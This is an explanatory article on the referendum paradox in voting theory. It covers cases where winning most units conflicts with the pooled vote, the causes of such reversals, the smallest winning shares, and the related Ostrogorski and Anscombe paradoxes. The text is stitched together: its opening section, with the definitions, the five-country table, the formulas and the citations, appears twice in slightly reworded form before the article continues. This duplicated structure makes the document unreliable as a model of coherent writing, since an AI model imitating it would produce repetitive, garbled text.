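# The referendum paradox: when a majority of groups overrules a majority of people

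## What is the referendum paradox?

The referendum paradox is a result in social choice theory, the field of economics and political science that studies how groups turn many preferences into one decision. In a vote between two options, officials can add up all the ballots, or they can find the winner in each state, district or country and then combine those local results. The same ballots can make one option win under the first method and the other win under the second, even without fraud or counting errors.

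A *unit* is a group whose members' votes are combined first, such as a state, district, canton or country. The *pooled count* adds up all individual votes regardless of unit. The *unit-first count* determines the result within each unit, then combines those results. A *reversal* occurs when the two counts give different winners, and the referendum paradox is the possibility of a reversal in a two-tier vote between two options. Unit-first counts are usually *winner-take-all*, meaning that the option that leads in a unit gets the unit's whole weight, whatever its margin.

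The United States elects its president by a unit-first count, which finds the winner in each group before combining the results. In 2000, the winner received fewer votes nationwide than his main opponent. Unit-first counts also decide who controls parliament in Britain, Canada and India, where each district elects one member. Constitutional referendums in Switzerland need both a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. The two kinds of majority can also conflict in surveys by country, whenever someone reports the majority view in most countries instead of the view of most respondents.

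### Five countries, fifteen citizens

Take five countries with three citizens each. All fifteen citizens vote, and each chooses A or B.

| | Citizen 1 | Citizen 2 | Citizen 3 | Votes for A | Votes for B | Country's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | A | A | B | 2 | 1 | A |
| Country 2 | A | B | A | 2 | 1 | A |
| Country 3 | B | A | A | 2 | 1 | A |
| Country 4 | B | B | B | 0 | 3 | B |
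| Country 5 | B | B | B | 0 | 3 | B |

The pooled count adds up all the votes, regardless of row. A has 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 6 votes and B has 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 9, so B wins with 60% of the vote.

The unit-first count begins within each country. A wins the first three countries by 2 to 1, and B wins the last two by 3 to 0. Each country then casts one vote for its winner, so A wins by three countries to two, with the support of 6 of the 15 citizens.

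The result comes from how the votes are distributed among the countries. A wins three countries as narrowly as possible, while B gets six votes in two countries that it could have won with four. The usual complaints about two-tier elections, such as small states having too many seats, can't explain the result, because the countries in the table have equal size and weight, and everyone voted.

Neither count depends on which citizen of Country 1 is the one who favors B. Except for two swapped rows, the letters are in the same order as in a table that Nurmi (1998) reprinted for another purpose in *Voting paradoxes and referenda*. The rows of that table are voters and the columns are issues.

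In general, suppose there are m units, with n_i voters in unit i, of whom a_i choose A. Then:

- in the pooled count, A wins if a_1 + a_2 + … + a_m > (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)/2;
- in the unit-first count with equal weights, A wins if a_i > n_i/2 in more than m/2 of the units.

For the five countries, A fails the pooled test, because 6 is less than 7.5, but passes the unit-first test, because 3 is more than 2.5. If the units have different weights, as American states do, the unit-first test compares the total weight of the units A wins with half the weight of all units. If a third candidate takes some of the votes, people usually still call it a reversal when the candidate with the most votes loses, even if that candidate won less than half the vote.

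Five units are more than the paradox needs. Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002), in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, set out the conditions for three states with n voters each. Writing n_1, n_2 and n_3 for the votes that A gets in each state, A carries states 1 and 2 and still loses the pooled count when

n_1 > n/2, n_2 > n/2 and n_1 + n_2 + n_3 < 3n/2.

There are five other cases of the same form, for the other pairs of states and for the mirror image in which B carries two states but loses the total. In the workshop slides *Election Inversions and the U.S. Electoral College*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2010) gives a small example that fits, with nine voters split into districts of (R, R, D), (R, R, D) and (D, D, D). R gets 4 of the 9 votes, less than half, but wins two of the three districts.

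*The Theoretical Shapley-Shubik Probability of an Election Inversion* (De Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) describes the unit-first count as a majority of majorities. The count applies majority rule within each district, then again to the district winners. I think this formula is part of why most people find reversals surprising.

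## What is the referendum paradox?

The referendum paradox is a result in social choice theory, the field of economics and political science that studies how groups turn many preferences into one decision. In a vote between two options, officials can count all the ballots together, or they can find the winner in each state, district or country and then combine those local results. The same ballots can make option A win under one method and option B win under the other, even with no fraud or counting error.

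A *unit* is a group whose members' votes are combined first, such as a state, district, canton or country. The *pooled count* adds up all individuals' votes regardless of unit. The *unit-first count* finds a result in each unit and then combines those results. A *reversal* occurs when the two counts produce different winners, and the referendum paradox is the possibility of a reversal in a two-tier vote between two options. Unit-first counts are usually *winner-take-all*, meaning the option that leads in a unit gets the unit's whole weight, whether it leads by one vote or a million.

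Unit-first counts decide presidential elections in the United States, where the winner in 2000 received fewer votes than his main opponent. They also decide who controls parliament in countries where each district elects one member, such as Britain, Canada and India. Switzerland uses both counts in referendums on its constitution, which need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons to pass. Surveys by country raise the same problem whenever someone reports the view that prevails in most countries instead of the view of most respondents.

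### Five countries, fifteen citizens

Take five countries with three citizens each. All fifteen citizens vote, and each chooses A or B.

| | Citizen 1 | Citizen 2 | Citizen 3 | Votes for A | Votes for B | Country's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | A | A | B | 2 | 1 | A |
| Country 2 | A | B | A | 2 | 1 | A |
| Country 3 | B | A | A | 2 | 1 | A |
| Country 4 | B | B | B | 0 | 3 | B |
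| Country 5 | B | B | B | 0 | 3 | B |

Pooling the votes from all five rows gives A 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 6 votes and B 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 9 votes, so B wins with 60% of the vote.

The unit-first count starts within each country. A wins the first three countries by 2 votes to 1, and B wins the last two by 3 to 0. Each country then casts a single vote for its winner, so A wins by three countries to two, even though only 6 of the 15 citizens support it.

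The countries in the table are equal in size and weight, and everyone voted, so the usual complaints about two-tier elections, such as small states having too many seats, can't explain the result. The result depends on how the votes are distributed across the countries. A wins three countries by the narrowest possible margin, while B gets six votes in two countries that it could have carried with four.

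Neither count depends on which citizen of Country 1 is the one for B. The letters are in the same order as in a table in Nurmi (1998), *Voting paradoxes and referenda*, except that two rows are swapped. Nurmi reprinted the table for another purpose, with voters as the rows and issues as the columns.

In general, suppose there are m units, with n_i voters in unit i, of whom a_i choose A. Then:

- in the pooled count, A wins if a_1 + a_2 + … + a_m > (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)/2;
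- in the unit-first count with equal weights, A wins if a_i > n_i/2 in more than m/2 of the units.

For the five countries, the pooled test is 6 > 7.5, which fails, and the unit-first test is 3 > 2.5, which holds. If the units have different weights, as American states do, the unit-first test compares the combined weight of the units A wins with half the total weight. If a third candidate takes some of the votes, people normally still call it a reversal when the candidate with the most votes loses, even if that candidate got less than half of them.

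Five units are more than the paradox needs. Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002), in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, set out the conditions for three states with n voters each. Writing n_1, n_2 and n_3 for the votes that A gets in each state, A carries states 1 and 2 and still loses the pooled count when

n_1 > n/2, n_2 > n/2 and n_1 + n_2 + n_3 < 3n/2.

There are five other cases of the same form, two in which A carries a different pair of states and loses the total, and three in which B carries a pair and loses it. The political scientist Nicholas Miller gives a small example in his workshop slides, *Election Inversions and the U.S. Electoral College* (2010). He splits nine voters into districts of (R, R, D), (R, R, D) and (D, D, D). R wins two of the three districts with four of the nine votes.

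*The Theoretical Shapley-Shubik Probability of an Election Inversion* (De Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) describes the unit-first count as a majority of majorities, which applies majority rule within each district and then to the list of district winners. The pooled count applies the same rule once, to all the votes together, and can produce a different winner.

### Names and early history

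The referendum paradox has many names. According to Miller (2011), in *Election Inversions by the U.S. Electoral College*, public commentators call it a "wrong winner", a "reversal of winners" or a "divided verdict", while scholars call it "representative inconsistency", the "compound majority paradox" or the "referendum paradox". Miller prefers "election inversion". These terms all refer to the same event, but "wrong winner" implies that the pooled count is the right one.

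Feix and colleagues use "compound majority paradox" as a synonym for the referendum paradox, but other writers use it for a whole family of puzzles about majorities built out of majorities. Nurmi uses it this way in *Compound Majority Paradoxes*, a chapter of a 1999 book. So does Kurrild-Klitgaard (2011) in *Election inversions, coalitions and proportional representation*, which lists the paradoxes of Ostrogorski and Anscombe beside the referendum paradox.

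The theory of reversals starts with the mathematician Kenneth May, who tried in 1948 to work out how often they should happen. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had remarked in passing six years earlier on how few votes could win a majority of districts, but both Miller and de Mouzon and colleagues call May's paper the first theoretical work on reversals that they know of. According to de Mouzon and colleagues, May assumed an odd number of districts of equal size, each with one seat and an odd number of voters, so that ties could not arise. He also assumed that every possible vote total in a district was equally likely and that the districts varied independently. Under those assumptions, the probability of a reversal rises slowly towards a limit of one in six as the numbers of districts and voters grow.

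Parts of the field then seem to have forgotten this. Half a century later Nurmi, a political scientist at the University of Turku in Finland, presented the referendum paradox as something the literature had not discussed, in an article whose bibliography does not list May. In 2002 Feix and colleagues wrote that no study had evaluated the likelihood of the paradox theoretically, although May had done so 54 years earlier. De Mouzon and colleagues note that Feix's research group later rediscovered some of May's results.

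Nurmi did add the name and a new setting, a country with an elected parliament that also holds a consultative referendum, which does not bind the legislators. *Referendum Design* (Nurmi 1997) gives an earlier version with 99 voters and calls the problem the "paradox of representation". The 1998 article has 100 voters, nine members of parliament (MPs) and the current name, "referendum paradox". In that example, party A holds six of the nine seats, and each of its MPs has 11 supporters, of whom 5 favour "yes" and 6 favour "no". Party B holds the other three seats, with 11, 11 and 12 supporters, all of whom favour "yes". In a referendum, "yes" gets 6 × 5 + 11 + 11 + 12 = 64 of the 100 votes. But if each MP follows the majority of his or her own supporters, parliament votes "no" by six to three.

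The units in this example are the groups of people behind each MP rather than places. For simplicity, the example counts only voters whose candidate won a seat. It also assumes that MPs know what their supporters think and act on it, which is a strong assumption for a real parliament. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the five countries.

Nurmi also gives a national example, with 3 million voters and 200 MPs who have 15,000 supporters each. Each of 167 MPs has 7,000 supporters who want "yes" and 8,000 who want "no", while the supporters of the other 33 all want "yes". "Yes" wins the referendum by 1,664,000 to 1,336,000, or about 55%, but 167 MPs have good grounds to vote "no". That is just over the five-sixths of the chamber that Finland's constitution required for an urgent constitutional amendment. Those MPs could, in principle, have written the losing side of the referendum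 into the constitution, and each could have said truthfully that most of their own supporters agreed.

Later writers kept the name but no longer required a consultative referendum. In *Referendum paradox in a federal union with unequal populations*, the paradox occurs whenever representatives from separate jurisdictions make a decision that conflicts with the one the voters would have made directly. The "referendum" is now usually a pooled count of votes across jurisdictions that either never took place or had no legal force.

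It is fair to question whether this is a paradox, since two different procedures can give different answers without contradiction. Nurmi uses the word loosely, for any case in which the relation between votes and outcome is counter-intuitive or in some sense unreasonable. Miller hedges, calling reversals paradoxical only "in so far as" one wants to. The practical worry, whatever the name, is that when both totals are public, two camps can each claim to have won and point to a majority.

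### How it differs from Condorcet's cycles

The best-known voting paradox is much older and needs at least three options. The Marquis de Condorcet described it in 1785. Suppose three groups of equal size rank options A, B and C from best to worst. The first group ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB. Two of the three groups then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preference is circular, so whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred another.

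Condorcet's paradox cannot occur with only two options because, ties aside, one has more support and there is no third option to complete the cycle. The referendum paradox needs only one yes-or-no question, so Nurmi judges it to be unrelated to Condorcet's. It also produces two conflicting winners, one from counting people and one from counting groups, rather than a cycle in which no option beats all the others.

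Reversals are also easier to detect than cycles. Detecting a cycle requires voters' full rankings, but in most elections voters name only their favourite, so cycles can go unnoticed. In an ordinary two-tier election, both counts come from the same published returns, so a newspaper can compare them the next morning. Nurmi's conflict between parliament and people is harder to detect if there is no referendum, since researchers then have to rely on opinion polls.

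A further difference is that with three or more options, voters can often gain by hiding what they want. In an example from Nurmi, 40% of voters rank the options A, C, B, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, B, A. If everyone votes for their favourite and the largest share wins, A wins with 40%, which is the worst outcome for the last group. By voting for B instead of C, that group can make B win with 60%. The published result would then be a poor guide to how many people preferred C.

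With only two options, voters have no reason to vote strategically. As Nurmi points out, voting for the option you don't prefer either changes nothing or makes the outcome worse for you. This is still true when the result is decided by countries. In the five-country example, a citizen who prefers A but votes B can only push their country towards B, and a country that moves to B can only push the overall result towards B. All fifteen citizens can therefore vote sincerely and A still wins by countries while B wins by people, so making voters more sincere can't be the remedy.

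A closer relative is Simpson's paradox in statistics, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a population reverses in the population as a whole. Nurmi illustrates it with a treatment for the common cold. In Evanston, 100 of 300 treated people recovered, compared with 30 of 100 untreated people. In Chicago, 50 of 100 treated people recovered, compared with 140 of 300 untreated people. The treated did better in both cities. But in the two cities combined, 150 of 400 treated people recovered, compared with 170 of 400 untreated people, because most of the treated lived in Evanston, where recovery was less common with or without treatment.

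Kurrild-Klitgaard calls the referendum paradox similar to this, and it is, in that the parts and the whole can give different results. But in the medical example both cities agree with each other and disagree with the total, which can't happen with votes on two options. If A has more votes than B in every unit, A also has more votes overall, whatever the size of the units. For B to win the overall vote while A wins most units, B must win at least one unit, and its margin there must outweigh A's leads everywhere else.

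## What makes the two counts disagree?

Three numbers describe each unit i. Let n_i be its share of everyone who votes, p_i the share of its own voters who choose A, and w_i its weight in the unit-first count, such as its share of the seats. (In the previous section n_i was a number of voters. Here it is a fraction, and both the n_i and the w_i add up to 1.) A's lead in each count is then:

- pooled margin: P = Σ n_i (p_i − 1/2)
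- unit-first margin: U = Σ w_i sgn(p_i − 1/2)

The symbol Σ means "add up over all units", and sgn, the sign function, is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a tie. A wins a count when its margin is positive, so a reversal occurs when P and U have opposite signs.

In the five-country table, n_i and w_i are both 1/5 for every country. P is (1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/2 − 1/2)/5 = −1/10, since A's 40% is ten points short of half. U is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/5 = +1/5.

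The two counts can disagree because sgn erases the size of each majority, turning a lead of one vote and a unanimous vote into the same +1. Aybas, Celebi and Dutt (2026), in *Representation in District-Based Elections*, write this step as a cutoff, with A winning every district where its share is above 1/2. The rule is sensible for any single district because it leaves the fewest people with a representative they voted against. Erasing the margins doesn't always change the overall winner. In North Carolina in 2016, Republicans won 53.3% of the vote for the US House and 10 of the 13 seats, which exaggerated their lead but didn't reverse it.

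In *Which Majority Should Rule?*, the philosopher Daniel Wodak (2024) gives an example with 55 voters in five districts of 11. Thirty-seven of the voters support Blue, and the winner changes when one Blue voter and one Red voter swap districts.

| Blue votes in district | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total | Districts Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 37 | 3 |
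| After the swap | 11 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 37 | 2 |

Nobody has changed their mind, and the pooled margin is the same in both rows. But District 3 has gone from +1 to −1, so Red now wins with 18 of the 55 votes.

It helps to split each term of the pooled margin into a size and a direction. Writing s_i for the sign of p_i − 1/2,

P = Σ n_i |p_i − 1/2| s_i and U = Σ w_i s_i.

Both counts add up the same pluses and minuses. The pooled count weights each one by the unit's majority in actual votes (strictly, half that majority, as a share of all votes), while the unit-first count weights it by w_i. If every w_i equals n_i and every unit has the same percentage majority, P is U times a positive constant, and a reversal is impossible. A reversal therefore needs weights that don't match the number of voters, percentage majorities that differ between units, or both.

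The formulas also confirm the contrast with Simpson's paradox, because if A leads in every unit, every term is positive, and so are both margins.

Miller sorts the causes of reversals into distribution effects, apportionment effects and rounding effects.

### Distribution: narrow wins and heavy losses

The districts in Wodak's example are equal in size and weight, so after the swap the two counts disagree only because of how the votes are distributed. Six votes are enough to win a district of 11. Blue has five more than it needs in each of the two districts it wins, and 15 votes in the three it loses, so 25 of its 37 votes don't help it win a district, while Red wastes none of its 18. Wodak (2023), in *The Democratic Imperative to Make Margins Matter*, notes that the outcome depends on the number of victories and not on their margins.

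With an odd number of equal units, A wins the pooled count if its average share across the units is above 50%, and wins the unit-first count if its share in the median unit is above 50%. A reversal happens when the average and the median fall on opposite sides of 50%. In the five-country table, A's average is 40% and its median is 67%.

A party's votes can be spread inefficiently because an opponent drew the boundaries or because its supporters live near each other.

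### Apportionment: weights that don't match the voters

Miller calls a system perfectly apportioned when each unit's weight is exactly proportional to the votes cast in it. Apportionment effects are the effects of departing from that standard.

Suppose 100 voters are divided into three units of 20, 20 and 60, with one seat each. A wins both small units by 12 to 8, and B wins the large one by 36 to 24. A therefore gets two of the three seats with 48 votes to B's 52. Each winner has exactly 60% of the unit's votes, so neither side's majorities are more lopsided than the other's. If seats were allocated in proportion to voters, B would win.

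Differences in turnout can also make the two counts disagree, even when the units have equal populations. Suppose three units have 100 adults and one seat each, but only 40 people vote in each of the first two, while everyone votes in the third. A wins the first two by 24 to 16 and loses the third by 40 to 60. A therefore takes two of the three seats with 88 votes to its opponent's 92.

Miller lists several ways the United States departs from perfect apportionment, including the guaranteed minimum of three electors per state, the need to allot House seats in whole numbers, and census figures that are between two and ten years old on election day. The census also counts residents rather than voters. Officials couldn't fix all of this in advance, because nobody knows before the election how many people will vote in each state.

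The United Nations General Assembly is a much more extreme case. Each of the 193 member states has one vote, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. The UNPA Campaign, which wants an elected UN parliament, calculated around 2012 in *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?* that the 128 least populous members had about two thirds of the votes and about 8.4% of the world's population. Governments cast these votes, so there is no popular total to compare them with, but the weights are unequal enough that a majority of states could easily overrule a majority of people.

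Bad apportionment doesn't automatically favour one side. The unit-first margin splits into two parts:

U = Σ n_i s_i + Σ (w_i − n_i) s_i.

The second sum is the contribution of the faulty weights. It creates a bias only when the overweighted units tend to vote the same way, because their contributions largely cancel if they are split between the two sides.

Perfect apportionment does not rule out reversals either. Wodak extends his 55-voter example by adding ten Red voters to each of the two districts that Blue wins after the swap. Those districts now have 21 voters each, and Blue still carries them by 11 to 10. If districts are weighted by their number of voters, Blue's two are worth 42 and Red's three are worth 33, so the twenty added Red votes make Red lose the election. Red now leads the pooled count by 38 to 37, so the result is a reversal in the opposite direction from the one before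 the voters were added, with perfect apportionment in both cases.

Distribution and apportionment can also offset each other. If Countries 4 and 5 in the five-country table had two votes each instead of one, B would win by four to three, matching the pooled count. These weights would be wrong because all five countries have the same number of citizens, but the error happens to compensate for B's wasted votes.

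### Rounding: units that tip all at once

Suppose A's support rises by the same amount everywhere. A's share of the total vote rises continuously, but A wins units one at a time, and each adds its full weight at once. The unit that gives A its majority will almost never switch exactly when A reaches 50% of the total vote. Miller compares the gap to a rounding error.

For example, suppose A gets 41%, 49.8% and 60% of the vote in three equal units. A has 50.27% of all votes but wins only one unit. With 0.3 points more in each unit, A would win two units and the election. With the same differences between units, A can lose with anything from 50% to just under 50.47% of all votes.

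The gap can easily favor the other side. If A had 39% in the first unit instead of 41%, a rise of 0.3 points everywhere would give it two units with only 49.9% of the vote. Miller distinguishes rounding from a real bias because small random changes in the local results can decide which side rounding benefits. Rounding matters only in very close elections, whereas a strong distribution effect can overturn a large majority.

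### Two popular explanations

Miller points out that neither the extra weight of small states nor winner-take-all is necessary for a reversal, though critics of the US Electoral College usually blame one or the other.

The five-country table shows a reversal without small-state bias. A reversal can also happen without winner-take-all. If the units of 20, 20 and 60 voters each split their single seat in exact proportion to their votes, A gets 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.6 of the three seats, or 53%, with 48% of the vote. Exact proportional splitting removes distribution effects, as Miller notes, but apportionment effects remain, and they help candidates who do well in small states or where few people vote. The unit-first margin becomes identical to the pooled margin only if apportionment is also perfect.

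Even a system with neither feature can produce a reversal if its electors are indivisible. Miller observes that when states divide whole electors in proportion to a nearly tied vote, the winner of a state with an odd number of electors leads by one elector, however large the state is. Suppose two states have 3 electors and 300 voters each, and a third has 55 electors and 5,500 voters, so that apportionment is perfect. Candidate A wins 51% of the vote in each small state, and candidate B wins 51% in the large one. A takes 2 of the 3 electors in each small state, and B takes 28 of the 55 in the large one. A wins by 31 electors to 30 but loses the popular vote by 3,001 to 3,099.

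### How little support can win?

Take k equal units with n voters each, where k and n are both odd so that nothing can tie. To win, A must carry at least (k + 1)/2 units, and each of those takes at least (n + 1)/2 votes. A needs no votes anywhere else. As Miller works out, the smallest winning total is

(k + 1)/2 × (n + 1)/2 votes.

Dividing by all kn votes gives a share of

1/4 × (1 + 1/k) × (1 + 1/n).

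With five countries of three citizens, the formula gives 3 × 2 = 6 votes out of 15, so the five-country table shows the most extreme reversal possible for its size. So does Wodak's example of 18 votes out of 55. As k and n grow, both brackets shrink towards 1 and the share falls towards 25%, or half the voters in half the units. John Stuart Mill had seen the general problem by 1861, warning in a passage Wodak quotes that a majority of the majority "may be, and often are, but a minority of the whole".

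Adding another tier lowers the limit. If voters choose district winners, districts choose regional winners and regions choose the overall winner, A needs only just over half of the voters in just over half of the districts in just over half of the regions. That is about 12.5% of all voters when there are many regions, many districts in each region and many voters in each district.

All of this assumes that the units have equal populations. If their populations differ but their weights are equal, A can win with bare majorities in the smallest units. With three units of 1, 1 and 98 people, the two people in the small units can outvote the other 98. If each population were a million times larger, the smallest winning share would drop from 2% to just over 1%, because A would no longer need everyone in the small units.

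| Units | Smallest winning vote | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units of 3 voters | 4 of 9 | 44.4% |
| 5 units of 3 voters | 6 of 15 | 40.0% |
| 5 units of 11 voters | 18 of 55 | 32.7% |
| 101 units of 101 voters | 2,601 of 10,201 | 25.5% |
| 3 regions, each with 3 districts of 3 voters | 8 of 27 | 29.6% |
| 3 units of 1, 1 and 98 voters, equal weights | 2 of 100 | 2.0% |

For the real Electoral College, the limit is a little below 25%. In *Winning an Election, Not a Popularity Contest*, Leinwand, Ge and colleagues (2020) looked for the set of states with the fewest total votes cast that together have at least 270 electors. They assumed the winner takes half the votes in those states and none elsewhere. On the 2016 figures, that candidate would win with 21.3% of the national vote.

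One way to win with few votes is to collect the smallest states first, as an earlier calculation by the broadcaster NPR roughly did. On the 2016 figures, its list of states gives a win with 22.8% of the popular vote. Leinwand and colleagues found a lower share by replacing eleven states, most of them mid-sized, with California, Texas and Georgia, which had the same total of 109 electors. Many people in California and Texas don't vote because the result looks certain, so it takes fewer votes to win each elector. In this case, low turnout reduced the votes needed by more than the small-state bonus did.

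Leinwand and colleagues also found an absurd case, in which the whole country moves to Washington, D.C., except for one person in each of the 50 states. Because the law doesn't let D.C. have more electors than any state, D.C. and every state would have about the same number, and a candidate could become president with 26 votes, one from each of 26 states.

These are limits on what the rules allow, and no candidate will win half the states by one vote each and get no votes in the rest. Leinwand and colleagues therefore ran a more realistic version, in which each party keeps at least its lowest recent share of the vote in every state. Even under these conservative assumptions, a Democrat could win the presidency while losing the popular vote by more than six points, and a Republican could win while losing it by an even larger margin.

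## How are the Anscombe and Ostrogorski paradoxes related to it?

The five-country table can also represent the opinions of just five people. If we read each row as a voter and each column as an issue, as Nurmi did, then A and B can be the positions of two parties that disagree on all three issues.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Preferred party | Issues lost in separate votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
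| Voter 1 | A | A | B | A | 2 |
| Voter 2 | A | B | A | A | 2 |
| Voter 3 | B | A | A | A | 2 |
| Voter 4 | B | B | B | B | 0 |
| Voter 5 | B | B | B | B | 0 |
| Majority | B | B | B | A | |

Suppose each voter chooses the party they agree with on more issues. Voters 1, 2 and 3 choose A, which wins the election by 3 votes to 2. But on each issue, three of the five voters agree with B, so the winning party holds the minority position on every issue. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described this in 1976 as the *Ostrogorski paradox*, after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early student of political parties.

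Now suppose there are no parties and the voters decide each issue separately. B's position wins all three votes by 3 to 2. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of the three issues, so a majority of the voters loses on most issues, even though a majority decided every issue. This is *Anscombe's paradox*, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe published, also in 1976, in *On frustration of the majority by fulfilment of the majority's will*.

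Both methods give a majority reason to complain. If party A governs, most voters disagree with it on each issue. If the separate votes stand, three of the five voters would prefer to have every decision reversed.

The two paradoxes occur together in this table, and some writers have treated them as one. Mbih and Valeu report in *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité* (2016) that Bezembinder and Van Acker considered them essentially identical in 1985, and that Nurmi and Meskanen showed in 1997 that they are not equivalent. Mbih and Valeu give an example of each without the other. In their example of Anscombe's paradox alone, five voters decide three motions, and their votes are yes-yes-no, no-no-no, no-yes-yes, yes-no-yes and yes-no-yes. Motions 1 and 3 pass and motion 2 fails, so the first three voters, a majority, each lose twice. Ostrogorski's paradox does not occur, because a party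 that supported all three motions would have four of the five voters on its side, and two of its three motions pass.

Rewording motion 2 as its opposite turns every "yes" on it into a "no" and every "no" into a "yes". The votes then match the table above, except for the order of the rows, with "yes" for B and "no" for A, and both paradoxes occur. Anscombe's paradox doesn't depend on the wording, because a voter who loses on a motion also loses on its negation, but Ostrogorski's depends on which positions the parties bundle together.

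Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, define the Ostrogorski paradox more broadly. They call the programme that takes the majority position on each issue the *issue-wise majority*. On their definition, an Ostrogorski paradox occurs if this programme loses a vote against at least one other programme. Anscombe's paradox is the special case in which it loses to its exact opposite.

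### Majorities along rows and down columns

We can take a majority of majorities in the table in two ways. If we start with the rows, we get each voter's party, and A wins the election because most voters choose it. If we start with the columns, we get the winner on each issue, and B wins on most issues. The Ostrogorski paradox is a conflict between these two results. The referendum paradox is a conflict between the rows-first result and the total count of the letters, which is 9 to 6 for B.

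If the numbers of voters and issues are both odd, the total can't tie, so whenever the two majorities of majorities disagree, the total disagrees with one of them. Every two-party Ostrogorski paradox of this kind therefore contains a reversal in which the units are either the voters or the issues.

Anscombe's paradox also contains a referendum paradox. It appears in a table with a row for each voter and a column for each issue, where a cell is marked if the voter disagrees with the majority on that issue. Marked cells are a minority in every column, so they are a minority of the whole table. But they are a majority in most rows, because most voters disagree with the majority on most issues. The rows are like countries and the marked cells are like votes for A, which are a minority overall but are distributed so that A wins most countries.

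The reverse isn't true, because the referendum paradox can occur without the other two. If the letters are rearranged so that voters 1, 2 and 3 all have A, A, B, the row totals stay the same. With the rows as countries, A still wins three of the five with 6 votes out of 15, so the referendum paradox remains. With the rows as voters, A now wins issues 1 and 2 by 3 to 2, and B wins issue 3 by 5 to 0. Party A holds the majority position on two of the three issues, so there is no Ostrogorski paradox. Only voters 4 and 5 lose more often than they win, so there is no Anscombe paradox either.

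The analogy is incomplete because the columns mean nothing in a two-tier election, where the first citizen of Country 1 has no special connection with the first citizen of Country 2, but matter as much as the rows when the table is about issues. Issues also require an assumption about how people turn several opinions into one vote, whereas a citizen in a two-tier election just votes for A or B. The assumption here is that people count agreements and treat every issue as equally important.

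The 9 to 6 total also means less in the voter table than in the country table, because it counts opinions rather than people. One person's view on library opening hours can cancel another's on going to war, so I think there is much less reason to treat the pooled count as the right answer.

### The rule of three-fourths

Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the majorities on the issues average at least three quarters of the vote, a condition Wagner (1983) named in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*. Some majorities can be smaller, as long as others are large enough to keep the average up.

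The proof counts the same agreements in two ways. Going down the columns, the average majority is the share of all cells in which a voter agrees with the outcome. Going along the rows, it is the average voter's share of agreements. Let f be the fraction of voters who lose on more than half of the issues. Each of them agrees with less than half of the outcomes, and everyone else agrees with at most all of them, so if f is above zero,

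average agreement < f × 1/2 + (1 − f) × 1 = 1 − f/2.

Anscombe's paradox requires f to be greater than 1/2, which makes the right-hand side less than 3/4. The paradox therefore cannot occur when the average majority is three quarters or more.

This is the 25% limit from the previous section in another form, since most voters can lose on most issues only if more than a quarter of the cells are marked as losses. The threshold can't be lower. Suppose there are 101 voters and 101 issues, and 51 voters lose on 51 issues each while the other 50 win on everything. If the losses are spread evenly across the issues, the average majority is 74.5% and the paradox still occurs.

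An average majority below three quarters doesn't mean that a paradox occurs. Every majority in the five-voter table is 60%, but they would also be 60% if two voters had AAA and three had BBB, and then only the two AAA voters would lose. The rule guarantees that there is no paradox when voters mostly agree, but it is of little use on closely fought issues.

### Cycles among programmes

A single yes-or-no vote can't produce one of Condorcet's cycles, but three yes-or-no issues make eight possible programmes, and these can form a cycle.

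If the same five voters prefer whichever programme matches more of their opinions, the majority's preferences form a cycle. BAA beats party A's programme, AAA, by 3 to 2, because the two differ only on issue 1, where three voters prefer B. In the same way, BBA beats BAA because of issue 2, and BBB beats BBA because of issue 3. But AAA beats BBB by 3 to 2, because voters 1, 2 and 3 each agree with A on two issues.

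A programme that loses to no other is a *Condorcet winner*. Baharav and colleagues prove that if all voters give the issues the same weights, only an issue-wise majority can be a Condorcet winner. Any programme that takes a minority position on some issue loses to the version that switches only that position to the majority one. So if the number of voters is odd and the issue-wise majority loses to another programme, there is no Condorcet winner. An Ostrogorski paradox in the broad sense always comes with a cycle. Bezembinder and Van Acker's 1985 article was about this relation between the paradox and cyclical choice.

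The issue-wise majority can lose a vote against another programme, but Laffond and Lainé (2009) prove in *Condorcet choice and the Ostrogorski paradox* that it always belongs to the *top cycle*. This means that a chain of majority victories leads from it to every other programme. In the example, BBB doesn't beat AAA directly, but it beats BBA, which beats BAA, which beats AAA. The issue-wise majority can fail a stricter test that allows at most two victories in each chain. Laffond and Lainé also prove that it is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other programme is better for someone and worse for nobody. Such a programme would agree with the voters more often in total, and the issue-wise majority already has the highest possible total.

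*The Sum of the Parts Can Violate the Whole*, by Saari and Katri Sieberg (2001), traces these problems to a loss of information. The electorate with two AAA voters and three BBB voters has the same totals on every issue as the five-voter table, but in that electorate BBB beats AAA. The issue totals alone can't show which electorate voted, because counting each issue separately loses the information about which opinions belong to the same person. Winner-take-all units lose the size of each majority instead. Saari explains Simpson's paradox the same way.

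Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker study a related case in which few or no voters chose the winning combination. Suppose three voters choose a president, a senator and a representative, and vote DDR, DRD and RDD, where D is a Democrat and R a Republican. Democrats win every office by 2 to 1, but nobody voted for DDD. Each voter still gets two of the three winners they wanted, so this isn't Anscombe's paradox.

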